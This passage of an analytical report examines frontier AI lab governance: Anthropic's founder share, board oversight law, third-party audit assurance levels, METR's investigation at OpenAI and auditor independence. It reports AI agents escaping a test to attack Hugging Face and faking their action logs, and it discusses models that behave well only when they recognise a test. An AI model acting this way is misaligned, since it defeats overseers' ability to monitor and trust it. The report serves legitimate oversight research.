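In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold one special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders would therefore win these votes even if every other shareholder opposed them.

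According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), if most of Anthropic's founders can't agree on a vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

Anthropic argues in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A plausible argument for the arrangement is that it protects a cautious chief executive. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for six months, angry investors could not vote in directors who would release it. That could matter soon, since the company paused some releases less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

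The founders' personal stakes would also shrink if they keep their promise to give away 80 percent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares. A charitable fund inside Anthropic holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own about 10 percent together, which would fall to about 2 percent after the donations. They would then have less to gain from a reckless launch than most people who control a company, although their combined stake would still be worth about $30 billion at the expected $1.5 trillion valuation.

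But the same share would also protect the founders if they became less careful, because investors worried about safety couldn't outvote them. The LTBT would then be the main remaining check. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule even the trust if employees support them. If so, Anthropic's employees could formally decide the kind of conflict that OpenAI's employees decided in 2023 by threatening to quit. Many of them care about safety, but many also own stock that could lose value in a long delay.

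Anthropic's directors also have a looser legal duty than OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This lets directors give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't forbid them to give up some safety for profit. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

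It is also unclear when a disagreement about releasing a dangerous model would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a release. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers rely on more ordinary boards. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an audit and compliance committee that oversees major risks in general. In 2024, its shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI to the committee's charter. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council consists of managers, not directors. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee has a similarly broad remit. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, does not appear to have a board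 committee for AI safety. The board reviews in the White House accord of September 2026 may lead all three companies to define their boards' responsibility for AI safety more clearly.

A committee that also handles accounting, privacy and competition law has little time for the details of a biology test. Founders control most of the votes at all three companies and at Anthropic, but only Anthropic has a body, the LTBT, that can choose a majority of the board against the founders' wishes.

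### When directors fail to look

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, holds directors legally responsible for monitoring their company. The rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they utterly fail to create such a system, or if they create one and then consciously ignore its warnings.

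This is a very low standard. Directors who make an honest but poor attempt are not liable, and the judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. For more than twenty years, nearly every such lawsuit failed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached it. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the directors had monitored food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so the board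 needed its own way to monitor it.

A Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise the subject when they chose to. According to the complaint, directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the lawsuit continue, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The Blue Bell case also ended in a settlement, so neither ruling was a final finding of liability.

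Shareholders suing an AI lab would probably have little trouble showing that safety is mission critical. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's founding purpose is to make advanced AI benefit everyone. The argument would be harder against Google or Meta, where frontier models are one business among many. It might not apply at all to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

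Showing that a lab's board had no system for monitoring safety would be much harder. OpenAI has the SSC and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, which is more than Blue Bell or Boeing had. A committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes would probably satisfy the court, even if it had no staff and rarely questioned what it heard. The duty therefore gives labs a good reason to create a safety committee but only a weak reason to make it effective.

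A more promising claim would be that directors ignored a warning. If nobody told the SSC about the agents' message board in May 2026, its members could not have consciously ignored it. But once OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, every director knew that the company's models could escape from a test. If a similar escape caused serious damage a year later, and the minutes showed that the board had barely discussed the subject since, the case would look much more like Boeing's.

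Courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable to shareholders for business risks that turn out badly. Successful claims have usually involved a company that broke the law, or safety rules like those for food and aircraft. Until recently, few such rules existed for frontier AI. California now penalises large developers that violate their own published safety frameworks, so a board that let executives ignore the framework could be tolerating a breach of the law, not just a business risk.

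However, the lawsuit would mostly benefit the company rather than the victims, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to it. If a model caused $100 billion of harm to the public and cost the lab $2 billion in fines and lost business, shareholders would sue the directors over the $2 billion. Only shareholders could bring the claim, though Anthropic's shares are now easy to buy because the company is listed.

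The threat of a lawsuit may still help a safety lead during a disagreement. Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight can ask a court for the board's minutes, so directors have a reason to record the lead's warnings and show that they responded. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A safety lead who counts as an officer may therefore be legally obliged to take a serious warning to the board, even if the chief executive prefers to wait.

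## What can an outside auditor establish?

With enough access, an outside auditor can establish whether the safety lead approved a lab's releases and what happened when the lead objected. Labs have rarely given that much access. Outsiders have mostly tested models or assessed a lab's written case that its models are safe, which reveals little about who has power inside the company.

### Testing models, checking rules and auditing companies

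Model evaluations are the most familiar outside check. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems, which the developers fixed before launch. The fixes are good evidence that someone at each lab acted on the findings. They don't show whether the safety lead could have insisted on the fixes, or whether the lab would have made them if the work had taken three months.

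A compliance review compares what a lab did with what its own safety framework requires. If the framework requires the safety lead's approval for every release, the reviewer looks for the approvals. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the company could pass a compliance review even if this happened before every launch.

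An audit of the whole organisation also looks at how decisions are made in practice. This is the best way to check how much authority a safety lead has, because their real power can differ from the written rules. For example, a lead with a veto might be afraid to use it, and a lab might always follow the advice of a lead who has no veto.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry group, describes a narrower role for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says they can confirm a lab's tests by rerunning them or examining the methods, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the lab lacks, such as classified knowledge about weapons. The Forum leaves broader auditing out of its report and advises labs to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

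The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to assessing governance with its "holistic review," in which an assessor follows the lab's reasoning from test results to a release decision. This could expose a launch that the evidence did not justify. But as the Forum acknowledges, documents show how a lab designed its safeguards, not how they work in operation. A reviewer could read a convincing argument for a release without learning that the safety lead had opposed it.

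### How thorough should a compliance review be?

A lab that commissions a compliance review has to choose who does it, what the reviewers may see, how they judge compliance, what the public learns, what happens after a bad result, and how often to repeat it. Homewood and colleagues offer three options for each choice, ranging from minimalist to more ambitious to comprehensive.

In the minimalist version of an outside audit, a Big Four accounting firm reads public statements, organisation charts and board minutes whenever the lab decides to hire it. The lab then announces that a review took place, and does not have to delay anything if the firm finds a breach. Such a review would be nearly worthless to outsiders, because a lab that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed.

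The more ambitious version is annual and adds a firm that specialises in testing AI models. The reviewers also interview staff and see internal reports and approval emails, and the lab publishes the overall result. In the comprehensive version, the reviewers also see system logs and everyday messages between staff, and the lab publishes a summary of the findings. In both these versions, the lab does not take certain actions until it complies in key areas.

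The more ambitious version of the audit would probably provide most of the benefit when checking a safety lead's authority. An approval email dated two days after a launch would prove that the lab had broken its own rule, and a reviewer could notice this without understanding the model.

This partly answers the objection that too few people have the expertise to audit a frontier lab. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance work and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and rate organizations such as METR the opposite way, so they suggest pairing the two. An accountant can find out whether executives overruled the safety lead, but judging whether the lead was right requires knowledge of frontier AI that fewer people have.

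Labs also worry, with some reason, that reviewers will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's premises, splitting sensitive material among several people and keeping a record of every file they open.

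The risk also depends on what the reviewers need to see. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of organisation charts as low, board minutes and approval emails as medium, and test results and system logs as high. Someone checking whether a safety lead can delay a release mostly needs names, dates and decisions, and the lab can remove the technical details. Confidentiality is therefore a much better reason to restrict access to a model's internal workings than to refuse a review of who approved its release.

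Staff may behave differently when they know a reviewer is coming. Homewood and colleagues summarise research from other fields, which suggests that people work more carefully when they expect an audit, and that some employees tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. But employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the reviewer cannot see. A reviewer who interviews many people separately has a better chance of noticing this than one who relies on messages.

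Anthropic has committed to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved the relevant releases, but would not have to assess whether the approvals were wise or whether the officer had felt free to refuse.

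### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine much more. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance.

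The scope is this broad because an auditor who examines one part of a company can easily mistake it for the whole. A lab might protect its public chatbot well while employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. An auditor might approve a model's safety filters a week before the lab loosens them, or find that the safety lead approves every public release but miss that nobody asks the lead about internal use.

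No auditor can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one AI system, signed statements from the company, a few internal documents and key staff | This system has no obvious problems | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
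| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | More of the systems' workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from across the company | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, document or decision, including internal messages about safety | The finding is very likely true of the whole company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
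| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | The finding holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, or compromised hardware |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the lab's tests to check that it ran them as described. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

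The January 2026 paper "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI for now, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026 if labs and auditors invested in it. It gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, with a lot of uncertainty about both. AAL-1 is a reasonable minimum for finding dangerous abilities in a model, but it is too low for checking a safety lead's power because it depends on statements from the executives whose decisions are in question.

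Models that recognise tests are another problem for the lower levels. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 percent of its ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who ran 100 tests would see no misbehaviour about 74 percent of the time. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 5 percent.

Auditors can respond by reading the model's written reasoning, where it may mention that it suspects a test, and by examining logs of its ordinary work. Under the proposal, they could read the reasoning at AAL-1 and examine the logs from AAL-2 upward. Neither method is certain to work, since a model might not write down its suspicion. This problem affects evidence about governance less, because a model's behaviour during a test doesn't change who signed off on its release.

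Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues would check more often the things that change faster, with automated monitoring of a model's behaviour, a review after each major release or incident, and a thorough examination of governance once or twice a year. The auditor would list the conditions each finding depends on and downgrade the finding when one of them changed. A finding about a safety lead's power should lapse when the lead leaves, the reporting line moves or the lab rewrites its framework. An audit of OpenAI's Preparedness team from June 2026 would have needed another review by August, after the reorganisation.

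### "Our safety lead can delay a release"

To illustrate the levels, suppose Birch, the weaker of the two hypothetical labs described earlier, publicly makes this claim. Birch made 12 releases in the past year. Its executives exempted four from review and rejected all three of the safety lead's recommendations to delay.

An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks on one of Birch's models. To check the claim, the auditor would have the safety framework, an organisation chart, a signed statement from management, an interview with the safety lead about reporting lines, and a few documents about that model's release. Nine of the 12 releases involved no overruled recommendation, so an auditor who picked one at random would miss the overrides 75 percent of the time. If Birch picked the model, it could make sure the auditor missed them. An auditor who missed them could honestly report only that nothing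 about that release had contradicted the claim.

At AAL-2, the auditor would also see release checklists, records of decisions and a log of the warnings that staff had passed upward, and could interview people in several departments. An auditor who examined only four of the 12 releases, chosen at random, would still have about a 25 percent chance of missing all three overrides. But with so few releases, the auditor could check them all, using a list compiled from Birch's computer systems so that executives could not leave out the ones they called minor. The auditor would then find that the safety lead could ask for a delay but had never obtained one.

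Even a full set of records could mislead an AAL-2 auditor if the lead had stopped objecting in writing. Suppose that before each formal review, an executive asked the lead whether there would be "any surprises", and the lead took this as a request not to object and complied. The records would show only uncontested approvals. A colleague might mention the pressure in an interview, but the auditor could not count on it.

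An AAL-3 auditor would have a much better chance of noticing that executives had pressured the safety lead, because they would read internal messages about safety and follow major decisions as they happened. They might see that the lead asked for three more weeks on Monday, had a call with the chief executive on Tuesday and withdrew the request on Wednesday. They could also see that the lead had received the test results only three days before launch. They would still miss pressure that executives applied entirely in person, unless someone told them about it.

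At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that Birch might be forging evidence. Tamper-evident logs would reveal a backdated approval, and records of all chip use could expose a model that Birch had given to a partner without telling the safety lead. Several audit teams would work independently, and Birch's staff could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. The auditor could then say with great confidence which releases had bypassed the lead.

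But none of this can establish what executives would do in a future dispute. If a lead has never asked for a delay, even a perfect record contains no example of executives accepting or refusing one. An auditor could partly address this with a drill, in which the lead withholds approval and the auditor checks whether the lab's release system stops the launch. A successful drill would show that the lead's decision has a practical effect, but not that the chief executive would tolerate a delay that cost the company a billion dollars.

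At OpenAI, an auditor could reject a strong version of the claim from the published rules alone, because they give the Head of Preparedness no veto. The auditor would need internal records to learn how often leadership follows the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At Anthropic, the published rules support the claim, so the auditor should concentrate on who can replace the RSO and whether the RSO has ever refused an approval.

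AAL-2 therefore offers the most assurance on this claim for the work and access it requires. The auditor would need decision records and interviews, which are a small part of a full audit, and would not need access to the model's internal workings. A lab that isn't ready for an AAL-2 audit of its models could still allow an audit of its release decisions at that level.

### What METR was allowed to see at OpenAI

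The most detailed public account of outsiders working inside a frontier lab comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted labs to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the lab's own investigation. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation.

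Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. That access alone was worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

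The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had locked the model away after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

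The visits show how much an investigator's conclusions can depend on access. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied a selection of records. METR later checked how complete the records were by taking 15 messages about the attack and looking for the agents that had written them. It succeeded for only three messages. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the records covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then provided a much fuller set, which let METR trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

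METR learned important things from the fuller records, including that some agents had faked parts of the logs of their actions. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the activity. OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third invitations, but METR had no right to them.

Three people could not read over a thousand very long records in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also been running about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. METR still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. A later investigation could reduce these problems by having another company's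 model check the same records.

The result is strong evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about how OpenAI managed them. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. In June, OpenAI staff advised that there was no need to stop the suspicious activity, and in July the company decided to resume tests after a server crash. Both events fell within the dates that METR could examine. But none of the seven agreed questions concerned staff decisions, so they did not cover who made these two, whether the safety lead knew, or whether the lead could have stopped the tests.

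The public has to rely on OpenAI for what happened before and after the attack. The company's 37-page account, published the same day as METR's, covers those events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see that account before publication and did not check it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

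A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* was glad that OpenAI had allowed the work but called it "way too narrowly scoped". That criticism seems right if the aim is to learn whether OpenAI's preparedness function works. Asking who received the warnings, and when, would have taken far less effort than reconstructing the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI could have answered with a few dated messages.

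METR had taken a broader approach earlier in 2026, when its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR said each company could decide which of its secrets METR could publish, but had no editorial control. An assessor who sees four labs can notice when one takes fewer precautions than the others, which would be difficult when investigating only one. METR examined whether agents could cause harm within the labs, but not whether a safety lead could hold back a release.

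### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of the pilot report with and without redactions, so METR could compare what the public would see with the full text. The pilot report argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of two Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

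METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again from an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which was the central judgement in that section. The claim could still be true, but METR published its disagreement under its own name.

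METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both is useful because a review of only the corrected text would not show the public what the lab would have said without the reviewer.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO approve each Risk Report, so a critical review is evidence about their judgement. It is much weaker evidence about their power, because METR assessed an argument and not the meetings in which people accepted it. If an RSO had doubted the February report but given in to the chief executive, the published argument would have looked the same as if both had believed it.

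METR's criticism of the February report came out in May, and a lab can release a new model in that time. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers' comments by the time the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) consider a report.

In its policy, Anthropic calls external review an experiment and says it will "work toward" making it a regular practice. For now, Anthropic has to get an external review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if it leaves important information out of the public version of a report on a model past the threshold for automated AI research.

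The rule about missing information gives Anthropic a good reason to publish more, since withholding less can spare it a review. But a report could disclose a great deal and still contain a bad argument, and it would then get a review only if Anthropic or the LTBT asked for one.

In a full review, the reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the redactions are justified, and they recommend ways to reduce the risks. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, so refusing them access could harm the company. However, they have no right to inspect decision records or interview the RSO, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions.

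The LTBT had not used its power to request a review by the time Anthropic published its August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thought the trustees should at least request one next time. They may not need to, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. If its next Risk Report covers a model past that threshold and leaves out a lot, Anthropic's policy will require a review.

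## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the lab be independent?

A lab that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else next time, so an auditor who wants the work again has a reason to report good news. Not every lab reacts this way. METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report and later reviewed another one. But evidence from other industries suggests that the pressure is strong, and that auditors report much more truthfully when the companies they audit no longer pick and pay them.

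Frontier labs choose and pay their evaluators much as banks, before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that missed the top rating at one agency could try another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* how agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, which then collapsed with the housing market.

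### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the readings.

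*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how auditors were chosen and paid at a randomly selected half, approximately, of 473 plants. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was initially a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how close an auditor's readings were to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

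At plants that still hired their own auditors, the audit reports were very unreliable. For particles in the air, the auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

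The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the pool paid them. This is the most important result for AI labs, because it suggests that vetting auditors for integrity would achieve less than changing how they get their work.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate audit.

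The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got random assignment, pooled pay and repeat visits together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else might also have changed between the two years being compared.

### What carries over to AI labs

An auditor chosen and paid by an AI lab has the same conflict of interest, and someone still needs to act on the findings. If an auditor truthfully reported that a lab's safety lead had no power, but nobody could penalise the lab or its executives, the report might have as little effect as an accurate pollution reading had at a slightly dirty plant.

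Repeat visits would work for only part of an AI audit. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, and a second AI auditor could rerun a test on the same version of a model or check the date on an approval email. But nobody can re-measure a safety culture this way. Employees may answer a second interviewer differently because they have had time to think or their manager has asked what they told the first one. Two honest auditors could also hear the same answers and disagree about whether staff feel free to object. A difference between their reports would not show that either had lied, so it would be a poor basis for an accuracy bonus.

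Planted test cases could partly fill the gap. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as forensic laboratories do to test their staff. An oversight body could, for example, give an auditor a set of release records in which one approval came two days after the launch, and see whether the auditor reports it. This would catch an auditor who ignores plain evidence, but not one who judges vague impressions too generously.

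Frontier AI also has far fewer companies and qualified auditors than Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Random assignment does little if only two or three evaluators can do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier lab would.

### When honesty pays

A simple condition captures these incentives. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

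chance of exposure × penalty > value of the future fees that honesty would cost.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a lab. A false, favourable report would keep the lab as a client for five more years, and an honest, critical one would lose it, so honesty would cost the firm $5 million. If a false report has a 10 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the firm $20 million in fines and lost clients, the expected penalty is $2 million, which leaves the firm $3 million better off on average if it lies.

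Raising the chance of exposure to 30 percent would bring the expected penalty to $6 million and make honest reporting more profitable than dishonest reporting. Tripling the penalty to $60 million would have the same effect in theory, but a small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying it. The other approach is to stop the lab from choosing its auditor. If the firm's future work no longer depends on what it reports, it loses no income by reporting honestly, and even a 1 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter dishonesty, unless the lab offers a bribe.

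This matters more for audits of governance than for tests of models. Nobody can re-measure a safety culture, so an auditor who rates one too favorably is unlikely to be caught. Reducing the fees at stake is therefore the more promising remedy.

Few auditors would knowingly lie, but the same pressure can influence which doubts they pursue and how strongly they word a finding. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

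A lab that chooses its auditors and which of their reports to publish can distort the public record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a lab's safeguards are borderline, and each of three auditors independently has a 50 percent chance of judging them adequate. If the lab hires one auditor, it has a 50 percent chance of getting a favourable report. If it hires all three and publishes only the best report, the chance rises to 87.5 percent. To detect this, the public would need to know about every audit the lab commissioned, including unpublished ones.

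### What financial auditing changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have put much more than the audit fee at risk. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a sample of each firm's audits and can fine or ban auditors, so a lax audit is more likely to be exposed. Compulsory fees from listed companies fund the board, so it does not need their goodwill. The act also bars auditors from selling a client many kinds of consulting, which reduces the business they could lose by being strict.

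Managers also lost the power to hire the audit firm, which a committee of independent directors now appoints, pays and oversees. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve outside reviewers of a Risk Report.

The company still pays its own auditor and can replace it. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the US securities regulator, told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the idea did not become law. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

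The inspections seem to have helped. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors outside the United States whom the board could inspect with auditors in countries that did not let its inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The effects of the independent committees and the limits on consulting are harder to isolate, because both began at about the same time as the board.

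Audit firms can also cheat their inspectors. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and revised some of that work. One source was a former board employee whom KPMG had hired. An AI oversight body would need to keep its choice of audits secret and track where its staff go to work after they leave.

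A cheaper measure is to make one person answerable for the result. Brundage and colleagues cite research which found that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them. The lead auditor of an AI lab could also sign a finding such as "executives never overruled the safety lead", at almost no cost.

### Who pays today's AI evaluators?

METR does not charge labs fees. According to its website, it runs mainly on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier lab employees. This strongly protects it against the usual conflict of interest, but it still depends on labs for access. They give it significant free model use, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation alone, and decide whether it sees unreleased models and internal records. The condition for honest reporting therefore still applies, with future access in place of future fees.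 METR's critical reviews show that it is willing to risk losing access, but a lab could still respond by not inviting it back.

Donations can also bias an evaluator. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming finding than a reassuring one, which could push the evaluator in the opposite direction from a lab's fees.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules prevent a lab from buying a particular finding, but Brundage and colleagues warn that even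 an auditor on a fixed fee may think future work depends on a favourable report.

A large firm can more easily afford to lose a lab's fees. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting company Accenture in 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. But a consulting company also sells services other than audits. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as Sarbanes-Oxley did for accountants.

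Specialist evaluators will find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients. Financial auditing often treats a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were five labs paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each, and would need at least seven such clients to get below 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for companies that don't develop frontier AI.

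### Staff who move between labs and evaluators

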